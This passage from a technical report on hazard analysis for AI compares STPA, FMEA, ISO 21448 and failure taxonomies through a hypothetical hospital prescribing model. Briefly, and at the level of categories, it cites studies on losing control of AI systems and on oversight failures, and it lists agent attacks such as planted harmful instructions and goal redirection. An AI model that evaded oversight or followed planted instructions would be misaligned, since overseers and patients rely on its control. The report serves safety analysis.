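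In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs what. Each controller issues control actions, such as an order to give a drug, and gets feedback, such as a blood test result. It also has a way of deciding what to do and a model of what it controls, which STPA calls a process model. The doctor's process model includes beliefs about how ill the patient is and how far to trust the drafts.

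An AI system's place in this diagram can change with the rules for its use. Rismani and colleagues studied an algorithm, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. The alarm is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but it becomes a control action if the hospital requires them to act on it, and the algorithm then belongs above the doctor in the diagram. A hospital that made its doctors justify in writing every draft they rejected would similarly move the drafting model upwards, even if its policy still left the decision to the doctor.

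The third step is to examine every control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these four ways to an order for the larger first dose.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The order leaves out the first dose |
| Given when unsafe | The order includes it, but the emergency department has already given it |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The patient gets it hours late, after an ordinary dose |
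| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The larger dose continues into the following days |

The first row contains the missing dose. Finding it took no insight into language models, because the analyst must consider "not given" for every control action. The hospital's assessors had asked only whether the doses on the page were wrong. The second row contains the double dose that was hard to find by FMEA.

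This works only because the table treats the first dose as a separate control action. Rismani and colleagues worked at a coarser level, where the entries concern the decision to treat rather than individual doses. They identified 12 unsafe control actions in the clinical use of the sepsis alarm, including a doctor failing to prescribe treatment for a baby with sepsis, a doctor prescribing too early after misreading the alarm, and an algorithm raising so many alarms that staff stop responding. At that level, "not given" means that the patient receives no antibiotics, so an analyst could finish the table without considering a course that lacks its first dose.

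In the last step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could cause an unsafe control action. The model may have learned from old prescriptions that lacked a first dose because emergency staff had already given it. The doctor may believe the software checks each draft against the treatment guidelines. Or pharmacists may add missing doses without telling anyone, so the people who maintain the model never learn of the problem. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they would lead the hospital to change the training data, the doctor's instructions and the reporting rules, respectively.

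### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Leveson argues in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components even if none of them has failed. In a well-known example, more reliable parts would not have prevented an accident at a chemical reactor. A computer controlled the reactor's catalyst flow and cooling water. Its programmers had instructions to make it leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm if anything went wrong in the plant. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and begun to increase the water. As specified, the computer held the water at a low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

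Whether anything failed in the reactor depends on the definition of failure. The computer met its specification, so it did not fail in Leveson's sense. But Avižienis and colleagues judge a service by what the system is for, and by that standard a control system that lets a reactor overheat has failed because of a fault in its specification. On their definition, an FMEA could include the accident. In practice, though, analysts usually compare each part with its written function, and here the written function was wrong. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also affects where analysts look.

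The *STPA Primer* also makes the stronger claim that the causes found with STPA are a superset of those found with other techniques. That could be true of an ideal analysis, but hardly of every real one, since a careful FMEA of each dose would find omissions that an STPA of whole treatments would miss.

Reliability engineers usually object that STPA produces no probabilities. It helps fill in the scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's table, but not their likelihoods. The hospital has a limit of 10 harmful errors per 100,000 prescriptions, and counting unsafe control actions can't show whether its system meets that limit. STPA's list of those actions also gives little guidance on which problem to fix first if the hospital can't afford to fix them all.

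In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considers the objection that a qualitative method is too subjective. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best method available, because data on the risks of the most capable AI models are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Mylius adds that quantitative methods can break down for unprecedented events.

The reply is reasonable for a catastrophe that has never happened, but much less persuasive for a hospital that issues thousands of prescriptions a month and could count its errors. The hospital's analysts could also combine the methods, using STPA to discover that the first dose might be missing, then measuring how often that happens and putting the figure in a fault tree. Probabilistic risk assessment needs a list of scenarios, and that list can come from STPA. The combination fails only where nobody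 can estimate the likelihood at all, which is usually the case for the rarest and worst outcomes.

### Cars that work as designed

Car makers ran into the same difficulty with automated driving. Their main functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. But a camera system can fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume without malfunctioning in this sense. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448 in 2022 to cover such cases. It addresses "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system whose specification or abilities fall short even though nothing is broken.

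Burton's insufficiencies (weaknesses in a model) and triggering conditions (inputs that expose those weaknesses) belong to this approach. ISO 21448 also counts gaps in the specification as insufficiencies. Engineers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not watching the road because the car steers itself.

In the hospital example, the insufficiency is that the model does not reliably include a larger first dose when the notes don't mention one. The triggering condition is an infection whose treatment starts with such a dose. The insufficiency does not harm patients on other treatments, so a trial in a ward that rarely used drugs requiring a larger first dose could have shown no problems.

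The standard divides scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The hospital's scenarios before anyone noticed the missing doses could have looked like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult with complete notes and a common infection | A child who might receive an adult dose |
| Unknown | Notes with an abbreviation that nobody tested but the model reads correctly | A course that needs a larger first dose |

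Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use, and then test the result. They look for unknown ones by analysing the system, driving long distances on public roads, running varied simulations and watching for new problems after the car goes on sale. An annex to the standard shows how to use STPA in this search. In the hospital, a nurse who reports a missing first dose makes the unknown scenario known. If the software then blocks any draft for the affected drugs that lacks a first dose, and tests confirm that the block works, the scenario becomes safe.

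This approach makes the gaps in engineers' knowledge more explicit than an FMEA worksheet does, because engineers have to plan a search for unsafe scenarios that nobody has described. It still can't identify those scenarios for them. Before a release, they have to argue that the remaining unknown risk is acceptably small.

ISO/PAS 8800, which followed in December 2024, extends the approach to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue more quickly than a full standard. It builds on both earlier standards, so engineers consider malfunctions as well as weaknesses in what a model has learned. It also covers the data, so a training set with too few children would itself be a safety problem. Neither document applies to hospitals, but a hospital could use the same distinctions with little change.

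### Limiting where the system operates

A developer can also reduce the number of scenarios left to discover by narrowing the conditions of use. Engineers call the stated conditions for an automated car its operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so its domain may cover only motorway driving in clear weather. Khlaaf proposes extending this idea to AI systems in general, arguing that nobody can sensibly assess a system's risk without knowing where and how people will use it.

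Khlaaf describes a language model's domain in five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. These replace categories such as weather and road type, which mean little for a language model. Assessors look for hazards in combinations of the five. They rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, choose measures to reduce the risk, and score the hazard again.

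One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent all groups of patients. The trigger is its use on darker skin, and the effect is a greater risk of missed cancers. In another example, a worker suffers mental distress from labeling hateful material to train a model. This can happen even if all the model's outputs are correct, and an analyst who examined only the finished product would not find it.

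The category of people also includes roles for a "human in the loop", the person who oversees an automated system. That person may be there to correct errors, take responsibility, slow the process down or merely be present as a "warm body", in the scheme's term. A doctor who has only 20 seconds for each draft may be little more than a warm body, even if the hospital's policy describes the job as correcting errors.

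A stated domain would protect some of the hospital's patients. If the domain covered only adults and the software rejected all other notes, the model could not cause a child to receive an adult dose by ignoring age. But the missing first dose affects adults with ordinary infections, and any useful domain would include them. The domain limits reduce what analysts have to examine, but they still have to examine the cases inside those limits.

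The main objection to the idea is that a general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses that its developer chooses in advance. People use the same model to draft prescriptions, summarise contracts and write poems. Khlaaf accepts that such models have too many applications for their risk to be assessed as a whole, and proposes assessing each intended use separately. Similarly, aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

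Khlaaf lists 17 applications, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which make 2,261 combinations without the other two categories. Restricting the assessment to a single application, such as health, leaves 133. This is practical for the hospital, which knows what it will use the model for. It helps the developer less, because the developer would need an assessment for every use that customers might invent. A developer could forbid the uses it has not assessed, but this would work only as far as the developer could enforce it.

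The table sets out what each method would have required for the hospital to find the missing dose.

| Method | Starting point | What counts as a failure | When the missing dose appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A part or step | A step that does not perform its listed function | If the function covers every dose in the course |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Anything that contributes to the event | If the event includes too little treatment |
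| STPA | Losses and control actions | An instruction that is unsafe in its context | If the first dose is a control action of its own |
| ISO 21448 | The intended function | A weakness that a situation turns into hazardous behaviour | If somebody predicts or encounters the situation |
| Operational design domain | The conditions of use | Use or behaviour outside the stated conditions | Not from the limits alone, because it occurs in ordinary use |

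### How the methods have fared on AI

In the most direct comparison so far, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to software that generates images from written descriptions. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead researcher then carried out each analysis in about 10 to 12 hours.

The first comparison covered the six filtering steps used to prepare the training data. FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. The second covered how the image model worked with other software in a product, and the totals were 14 and 16. The contents of the lists are more informative than the counts, which are weak evidence of which method is better because the lists were not meant to be complete and the same person led all the analyses.

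Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed before. A filter meant to remove text in other languages could also remove new English words, many of which originate in marginalised groups, and artists from those groups might then find the software less useful. With STPA, the researchers also found failures between teams, such as the people responsible for ethical requirements delivering them too late for the engineers to build the filters. An FMEA of the filters would not normally include this, because late requirements are not a filter malfunction. An FMEA of the company's planning process could have included it, so the difference is partly in what each method encourages analysts to include in their diagrams.

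In an earlier study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees welcomed the structure both methods offered. They found it easy to name failure modes but doubted they could name all of them. Some also said a large model is difficult to divide into functions because its abilities are spread through it without clear boundaries. Several asked how either method would work for a system with no defined application, an objection Khlaaf later tried to answer.

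The interviewees did not agree on what they were looking for. A product manager said that sociologists thought in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. A research scientist said that nobody could tell whether some future risks were 10 or 90 per cent likely, which makes FMEA's likelihood score hard to use. Others thought that their companies rewarded launches too heavily for either method to catch on. The interviews show what practitioners expected of the methods on first impression, not how well the methods work. The interviewers explained each method in about five minutes, none of the participants was a safety engineer, and the interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before chatbots came into wide use.

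Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used STPA on the sepsis alarm, an automatic insulin system and an image generator. They kept its four steps but had to apply them differently. Engineers traditionally use STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, but people disagree about many harms from AI. They therefore added losses such as loss of privacy and creativity to the usual injuries and damage. They also added a kind of loss scenario in which a system's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. In the hospital, an update from the model's supplier could alter the drafts overnight without changing anything in the control diagram.

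The insulin study shows how much the diagram influences the result. In the part of the analysis that covered the device itself, the researchers identified 17 unsafe control actions. All of them concerned the physical control of insulin, mainly too much or too little of it, rather than social or ethical risks. The diagram for that part contained an algorithm, a pump, a glucose monitor and a patient who made no decisions, so it included little that could lead to a social or ethical risk. The researchers acknowledge that analysts can leave people and institutions out, and they suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

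The evidence for the sepsis alarm is also limited because doctors were not yet using it. The algorithm was running in the background for research, so the researchers could check their scenarios against published work and expert opinion but not against what happened on the ward.

Two studies in 2025 applied STPA to the most capable AI models. In one of them, Mylius reported that the companies developing these models described workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety policies, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to the oversight of an AI system inside a company and found human and organisational causes of failure as well as technical ones. An earlier published safety argument for the same situation had not made some of these causes explicit. That argument was only a sketch, so it was easy to improve on, and Mylius accepts that other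 systematic methods might have found the same causes.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used the method to organise the ways people could lose control of an AI system. Like Leveson, they stress that a system can become dangerous while every component behaves as intended. They analysed only a simple arrangement of one controller and one controlled process and left systems of several AI agents for later, which is a considerable restriction now that companies commonly run agents in teams.

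Both 2025 studies show that analysts can apply STPA to advanced AI, but it is harder to show that doing so prevents harm. The closest thing to a practical result that Mylius cites comes from ordinary software at Google, where two engineers worked part-time on an STPA for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this judgement was made in hindsight about a system with a long record. Mylius recommends a pilot inside an AI company that would record the cost of the analysis and compare the hazards it found with those already found by the company's existing methods.

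## Published lists of AI failures: coverage, revision and agreement

The hospital's analysts can start from published lists of the ways AI systems fail, which companies and universities have compiled, and ask whether each entry could happen on the ward. This is quick and may bring up failures the analysts would otherwise have missed. But the hospital also adopts the compilers' definition of failure and inherits any omissions.

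### How Microsoft's lists changed

Microsoft has published three such lists since 2019. The first, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), divides failures by whether somebody meant to cause them. It lists 11 intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones, in which the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

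Read strictly, the second definition covers only outputs that are correct in some sense, so it excludes much of what worries a hospital, such as an adult dose for a child. The entries are broader than the definition. One covers systems that give wrong answers when images are tilted or noisy. Another is incomplete testing, which Avižienis and colleagues would not call a failure, because it only explains why nobody noticed a fault. An analyst who assigned each entry a separate likelihood could easily count the same event twice.

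The intentional half has a clearer benefit because a checklist based on break-ins would have omitted seven of the 11 attacks. In those seven, the attacker gains no unauthorised access in the traditional sense and uses the system much as a customer would. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that developers and lawyers tended to think of traditional software attacks when they heard about a machine-learning failure.

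In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, published a list of ways AI agents can fail. An agent is a model that can produce text and also take actions, such as looking up a record or placing an order. The team drew on its own tests, consulted other groups in the company and interviewed outside developers.

The 2025 list sorts failures by effect instead of intention. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure often harms users or society, for example by giving some users a worse service than others. An attack that made the hospital's model omit doses would be an intentional failure on the 2019 list. On the 2025 list it could be either a security or a safety failure, because it would damage the system's integrity and harm patients.

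The second version followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and reports that a year of testing agents in use confirmed some predictions, falsified others and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The announcement does not say which predictions were false, although that would help readers judge the next set. The weakness that testers exploited most consistently, human approval of an agent's actions, was already on the 2025 list. This matters to the hospital because its safety calculation depends on a doctor who approves drafts.

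The update added seven categories:

- outside components that carry harmful instructions
- redirection of an agent's goals
- misplaced trust between agents
- misleading content on the screens that some agents operate
- contamination of the material that builds up during a long session
- abuse of the standard connections between models and tools
- disclosure of a system's internal details

Microsoft added them for different reasons. The 2025 list had covered agent takeover but hadn't distinguished it clearly enough from goal redirection, so that new category partly reflects a finer distinction. Agents that operate screens had moved from research into products, and the first version had no real precedent for attacks on them. A list can therefore grow because its compilers draw finer distinctions, because the technology changes or because they missed something, and only the last means the old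 list was incomplete when they wrote it.

All seven additions concern attacks or information that helps attackers. This is expected, since the update followed a year of work by red teams, who play the role of attackers. A red team is unlikely to discover that a model leaves out first doses, because this happens without an attack. The lack of new accidental failures in the update is therefore weak evidence that there were none to find.

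### A list built from records

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) started from records of what had gone wrong in systems where several agents share a task, for example with one writing a program and another testing it. They counted a run as a failure if the system did not achieve the task's objective.

The researchers gathered more than 150 traces from five systems. A trace is a full record of what the agents wrote and did, and these averaged more than 15,000 lines. Annotators read the traces, gave each problem a short label and compared every new label with the existing ones. They stopped when they found no new kinds of problem in further traces, after each had spent over 20 hours reading. The researchers then grouped the labels into a draft list and revised it until three annotators applied it in much the same way.

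The result, called MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group, with 42 per cent of the failures, concerns the system's design and instructions, and includes agents that disobey the task or repeat a step. The second, with 37 per cent, concerns coordination, such as when an agent withholds information or doesn't ask for clarification. The third, with 21 per cent, concerns checking, and includes runs that stop too early. These shares come from systems that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

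Stopping when nothing new turns up is a sensible rule, but it applies only to traces like the ones already read, which came mostly from programming, mathematics and office tasks in test environments. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that MAST covers every failure.

### What the list leaves out

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared MAST with a much broader collection. They extracted 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. They drafted a list of failure types from the papers and then applied it to the GitHub records, adding a type whenever several records had a cause that no existing type described. The final list has 65 types. Each record also has a label for whether the main responsibility lies with the agent, something outside it or both.

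Li and colleagues explain the second label with the example of an agent whose request to an outside tool fails. The user may see the same symptom whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the agent made up a wrong value for the request, developers need to fix the agent. If the request was valid but the service was down, they need to monitor the service. If the service sent back a garbled reply that the agent did not check, they need to fix the boundary between the agent and the service.

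When the researchers matched their 65 types to MAST's 14 modes, 63 per cent of the GitHub episodes and 67 per cent of the records from papers fell into types with no counterpart. Every MAST mode matched at least one type. The researchers also judged 50 randomly chosen episodes individually and concluded that MAST could not express 39 of them.

Much of the gap comes from a difference in scope. MAST covers how agents work together, and it makes finer distinctions on that subject than the longer list does, so Li and colleagues do not claim that their list is better for every purpose. But MAST has no entry for an outside service that stops working, and failures of outside services and tools were the most common type on GitHub, at 26 per cent. If the hospital used only MAST, its risk table would have no row for a breakdown of the drug database.

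MAST does not always fit even systems with several agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. Several of their failures are not in MAST, and three MAST modes, including the loss of a conversation's history, do not arise because they require a shared process. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that settled on a midpoint while seeking consensus, a failure that did not cleanly match any single MAST entry.

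Li and colleagues also froze their list and then collected 12 newer studies, from July 2025 to September 2026, to test it. Of the 69 failures in those studies, 68 fitted an existing type. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The new failures came from research papers, like those used to draft the list, and the 65 types include general labels for cases where the evidence supports nothing more specific.

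### Failures that leave a record

The two halves of Li and colleagues' collection look very different.

| Type of failure | Share of records from papers | Share of records from GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Outside service or tool fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Agent plans badly | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Bad plans appear more than ten times as often in research records as in records from practice. This more likely reflects who writes the records than a real difference in how common bad plans are. Programmers usually report a problem after something visibly breaks, and a service that rejects a request tends to produce an error message. An agent with a bad plan may return a poor answer without anything to prompt a report. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, confirms that faulty runs often finish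 without any clear error signal. Researchers are interested in how models reason and plan, and few would write a paper about a brief service outage.

The search itself probably widened the difference. To find GitHub records, Li and colleagues combined terms for AI agents with words such as "crash", "timeout" and "bug", which favour visible breakdowns. The share of failures that arose while the agent was carrying out its task was about 47 percentage points higher on GitHub than in papers. A few large projects were not responsible, since the gap stayed between 43 and 47 points when Li and colleagues left out the ten largest projects or weighted the projects differently. The contrast between the two collections is therefore secure, but it is weak evidence of how often each failure happens, because neither collection can distinguish unreported failures from those that never occurred.

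The hospital would have the same problem with its own records. Its IT help desk would log every breakdown of the drafting software but probably no missing first doses, while a medical journal might publish a study of missing doses that doesn't cover breakdowns. An assessor could use both sources to identify failures for the risk table, but would have to check a sample of prescriptions to estimate their likelihoods.

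### Lists compiled by software

Reading traces by hand is too slow for a system that produces thousands of them a day. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) used AI models instead. One model looks at images from the moments around a robot's failure and writes down a probable cause. Another sorts these explanations into classes several times, with differently worded instructions each time, and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each failure to the classes that fit.

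The researchers tried this on 100 simulated videos of a kitchen robot, for which experts had defined eight failure modes. To measure coverage, they found the closest match for each expert mode, scored it from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores. The merged list scored 1.0 and single attempts averaged 0.9. The explanations were less reliable. Another AI model judged that they matched the experts' reasons for 76 per cent of the simulated failures and 57 per cent of those on a real robot.

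A second experiment gives better evidence because it measured what happened to the robot. In a simulated office, the software found that a robot often hit thin objects and featureless walls. After the researchers collected extra training examples from places with such obstacles, the failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent. The same number of examples from all over the building reduced it only to 34 per cent.

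However, the software received only runs that ended in a collision, so somebody had already decided what a failure was. A run in which the robot went to the wrong room without touching anything would not have been in the data. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that no single list is the correct one, and that sorting the same failures differently could give another useful view of them.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used software and manual editing to build a list of failures from 3,211 failed debates, in which several models discuss a question and revise their answers. Before seeing the list, annotators described in their own words the errors in 200 of the debates. The researchers could match 93.4 per cent of these errors to a specific entry. This is a fairer test than showing people a list and asking whether it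 fits, but annotators can also miss failures. In *MASIF* (2026), two annotators checked 45 traces that an AI model had already labelled and found 21 further failures. Both annotators noticed only five of these, so a third would probably find more.

Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 debates that ended with the right answer and found at least one error from the list in 91.2 per cent of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35 per cent of both successful and failed debates, but models persisted with a wrong view of the question in 8 per cent of successful debates and 60 per cent of failed ones. Many entries on the list are therefore errors in Avižienis and colleagues' sense, which may or may not lead to a failure. A developer who looked only at failed debates might put a lot of effort into reducing reasoning errors, even though they are just as common when the answer is right.

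### Measuring agreement

To estimate how often a failure happens, people have to count it, and their counts mean little if they disagree about what belongs in the category. The simplest measure is the share of items to which two people give the same label. But they would sometimes agree even if they guessed, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

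Li and colleagues' check of MAST provides an example. They decided in two ways whether MAST could express each of the 50 sampled episodes. Matching by type put 33 episodes outside MAST, and individual inspection put 39 outside. The two verdicts agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes, or 72 per cent. The agreement expected by chance is 0.66 × 0.78 + 0.34 × 0.22 = 0.59, so

κ = (0.72 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) ≈ 0.32

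The two totals look fairly close, but the methods often disagreed about which episodes MAST could express, so coverage also depends partly on judgement.

The table gives kappa for the labels themselves in four studies.

| Study | Who labelled | What they decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Three people | Which MAST modes were present | 0.24 in the first round, 0.88 in the final rounds |
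| Li and colleagues | Two people in the final check | Which of 65 types applied | About 0.3 to 0.4 across labels in the pilot; 0.65 (GitHub) and 0.72 (papers) later |
| Luan and colleagues | Three people | Which of four categories was the main one | 0.62 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two AI models | Which of 4 to 15 modes applied | 0.23 to 0.64, depending on the task |

MAST's 0.88 is by far the highest figure. After the weak first round, the annotators discussed their disagreements and rewrote, merged, split or dropped modes. They then tried the revised list on fresh traces, so they could not simply repeat answers they had already agreed on. But each round used only five traces, so the 0.88 is based on ten at most, and the annotators had helped to write the definitions. On systems and tasks that the researchers had held out while developing the list, the figure was 0.79.

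Li and colleagues blamed their low pilot figures largely on unclear borderline cases and tightened the labelling rules before the main work. A second annotator, trained on separate examples, then labelled 150 GitHub failures and 80 records from papers without seeing the earlier labels. This check was larger and more independent than MAST's, and agreement was lower.

A shorter list does not necessarily improve agreement between annotators. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced MAST to four categories and trained their annotators before having them label 536 failed runs. Agreement on the main category was still only 0.62, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

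Huang, Cheng and colleagues (*BenchTrace*, 2026) compared how two AI models labelled failures in games, shopping and travel planning. They attribute the lowest agreement scores (kappa), 0.23 and 0.30, to more complex lists of failure modes. But the number of modes does not explain the difference, because the task with the most, 15, had the second-highest kappa, and one of the two tasks with the lowest kappa had only six. The scores also leave out some disagreement, because Huang and colleagues calculated them only for failures that both models marked as important and placed at roughly the same point in the run.

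These kappas are not strictly comparable, because choosing one of 65 types is a different task from deciding whether each of 14 modes is present. But agreement was poor where the researchers measured it before refining their definitions, and the very high figure comes from the smallest sample.

People also disagree about whether anything failed. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had caused each failure. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent and only one marked 56.1 per cent. An assessor who accepted every mark would count about six times as many faulty steps as one who required all three to agree.

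### The right label or a shared habit

Training annotators on the same examples raises kappa, but a high kappa cannot show that their labels are correct. Two people who agreed to blame the agent whenever a tool request failed, and the outside service for everything else, would have a kappa of 1 and would often be wrong. Of the 771 GitHub failures that occurred while an agent was carrying out an action, Li and colleagues traced 61 per cent to causes outside the agent.

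Some of the rules that produce agreement are openly conventions. Li and colleagues assign each failure to one main stage, even if several contributed. They choose the stage where the defect entered, if the record shows it, and otherwise the stage where it first became visible. Another team could choose the last stage where someone might have caught the problem, agree with each other just as well, and produce a very different table.

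Discussion can also create agreement without new evidence. The three annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) first worked separately. Their agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible for a failure and 0.64 on which step was decisive. They then discussed the doubtful cases until all three agreed. Because the procedure required unanimity, the final agreement adds no evidence beyond the first-round figures that the labels are right. Luan and colleagues let a fourth reviewer overrule the other three, whose combined labels differed from the fourth reviewer's final set of categories in 21 per cent of cases.

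A shared convention is still useful. If the hospital counts missing doses the same way every month, it can see whether they are becoming rarer, even if others would define the category differently. The convention helps less in choosing a repair, because the right repair depends on what caused the failure.

Another way to test a failure's label is to compare it with the repair. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures and found 17 whose records showed how developers had fixed them. Ten of the 17 were attributed to causes outside the agent, and developers had fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven were attributed to the agent, and developers had fixed four of those by changing the agent. The sample is small, though, and the annotators could have seen the fix when they chose the label.

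Luan and colleagues replayed each failed run up to a suspicious step, made a correction suited to the type of failure and let the agents continue from there. A single such correction repaired 20 per cent of the failures, while the best method that restarted the task from the beginning repaired 6.9 per cent in up to three attempts. This is good evidence that the diagnosis often contained useful information. When a correction did not work, however, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the correction inadequate. Chance also affected the results, because the original failure recurred in only 68 per cent of plain reruns.

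### One failure under three lists

Suppose the hospital turns its drafting model into an agent that looks up standard courses in a drug database, and adds a second agent to check the drafts. The database's supplier then changes the format and moves the larger first doses to a separate field. The first agent receives a record without the first dose and copies that record into a draft. The second agent checks the draft against the same record, finds that they match and approves the draft.

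| List | Likely class | Fix it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | The system cannot adapt to conditions that differ from its tests | Test the agents with altered records before use |
| MAST | Incomplete verification | Give the checking agent a second source |
| Li and colleagues | Mixed responsibility, because the tool's reply was incomplete and the agent did not validate it | Reject any record that lacks an expected field |

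All three classifications are reasonable, but their fixes prevent different failures. Rejecting incomplete records would prevent this failure, but not those where the model itself omits the first dose. Giving the checking agent a second source could let it catch both kinds of omission, but only when it notices the difference. An AI incident database that sorted events by harm would record an injured patient, which does not indicate any particular fix.

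The choice of list would also affect the risk calculation. An assessor using the first list would ask how often conditions change in ways the tests did not cover. An assessor using MAST would ask how often the checking agent misses an omission, and one using Li and colleagues' list would ask how often the database sends an incomplete record that the first agent accepts. Each answer covers only part of the chain of events that led to the missing dose. An assessor who entered all three classes in the risk table as separate scenarios would count one failure three times.

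## Experiments with separate teams assessing the same system

Annotators who label failures start with the same list of categories, but a team that assesses a whole system has to write its own. The people who rely on the assessment usually see only one team's version. To find out how much an assessment depends on the team, researchers have had several teams assess the same system separately. The largest of these experiments concerned chemical plants, but a small one in two English hospitals is closest to the case of the missing first dose.

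### Two teams and two antibiotics

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined two FMEAs that hospital staff carried out in 2009. The two groups, at large teaching hospitals in the same National Health Service trust, each assessed the prescribing, giving and monitoring of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers had invited 70 people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff, and 14 took part.

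Both groups divided the process into five similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping or continuing it. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The researchers reported the overlap as 17 per cent because they divided by all 100 entries, which counts each shared failure twice. The lists contained 83 different failures (50 + 50 − 17), so the overlap was about 20 per cent.

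Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks. If the two groups found failures independently, and if every failure was equally easy to find, the same reasoning gives

total failures ≈ (50 × 50) / 17 ≈ 147

About 64 failures would then have been on neither list. The assumptions are doubtful, though. Both groups would tend to find the obvious failures, which makes the estimate too low. They may also have described the same failure in different words or at different levels of detail, which would make it too high.

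Incident reports provide more direct evidence that both lists had gaps. Shebl and colleagues searched the trust's database for incidents involving the two drugs between January 2006 and January 2009. After exclusions, such as incidents involving children or patients on dialysis, 22 remained. Thirteen were of types that the groups had listed. Of the other nine, two involved a drug chart with the wrong route for the medicine, and seven involved omitted doses.

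The missing first dose in the earlier example was invented, but here two groups of professionals overlooked omitted doses in a real hospital process. Combining their lists would not have helped, because neither list included omitted doses. The groups may have concentrated on ways of giving a dose wrongly and assumed that somebody would give it. They could have found the problem in their own trust's records, since the incidents all happened before the study's FMEAs or around the time the FMEAs began. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams consult such records instead of relying only on experience.

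With two teams and 22 incidents, the study is too small to show how much a typical FMEA misses. Hospital staff also report only a fraction of what goes wrong. In one comparison that the researchers cite, a reporting system picked up about 6 per cent of the harmful events that reviewers found in patients' records. Omitted doses could be overrepresented if they are easier to notice than other mistakes. But seven reports in three years show that the failure was real, and an assessor using either list would have given it no likelihood.

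The researchers also asked 56 people who had declined to join the groups to review the results. Only three replied, all of them senior doctors. One pointed out further omissions, including allergy checks and records of the patient's weight and age.

### Why multiplying the scores doesn't work

The groups also gave markedly different scores for severity and difficulty of detection, so they ranked their failures differently. Even if they had agreed on the scores, the ranking would not have been sound, because FMEA multiplies scores that indicate only order.

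A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The likelihood scale in the hospital study has the same problem. A score of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 therefore makes a failure six times as frequent and raises the risk priority number by 60 per cent. Going from 8 to 9 makes it eight or nine times as frequent again, but raises the number by only 12.5 per cent.

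Shebl and colleagues give an example, based on an earlier critique by Bowles, of two failures with the same priority number:

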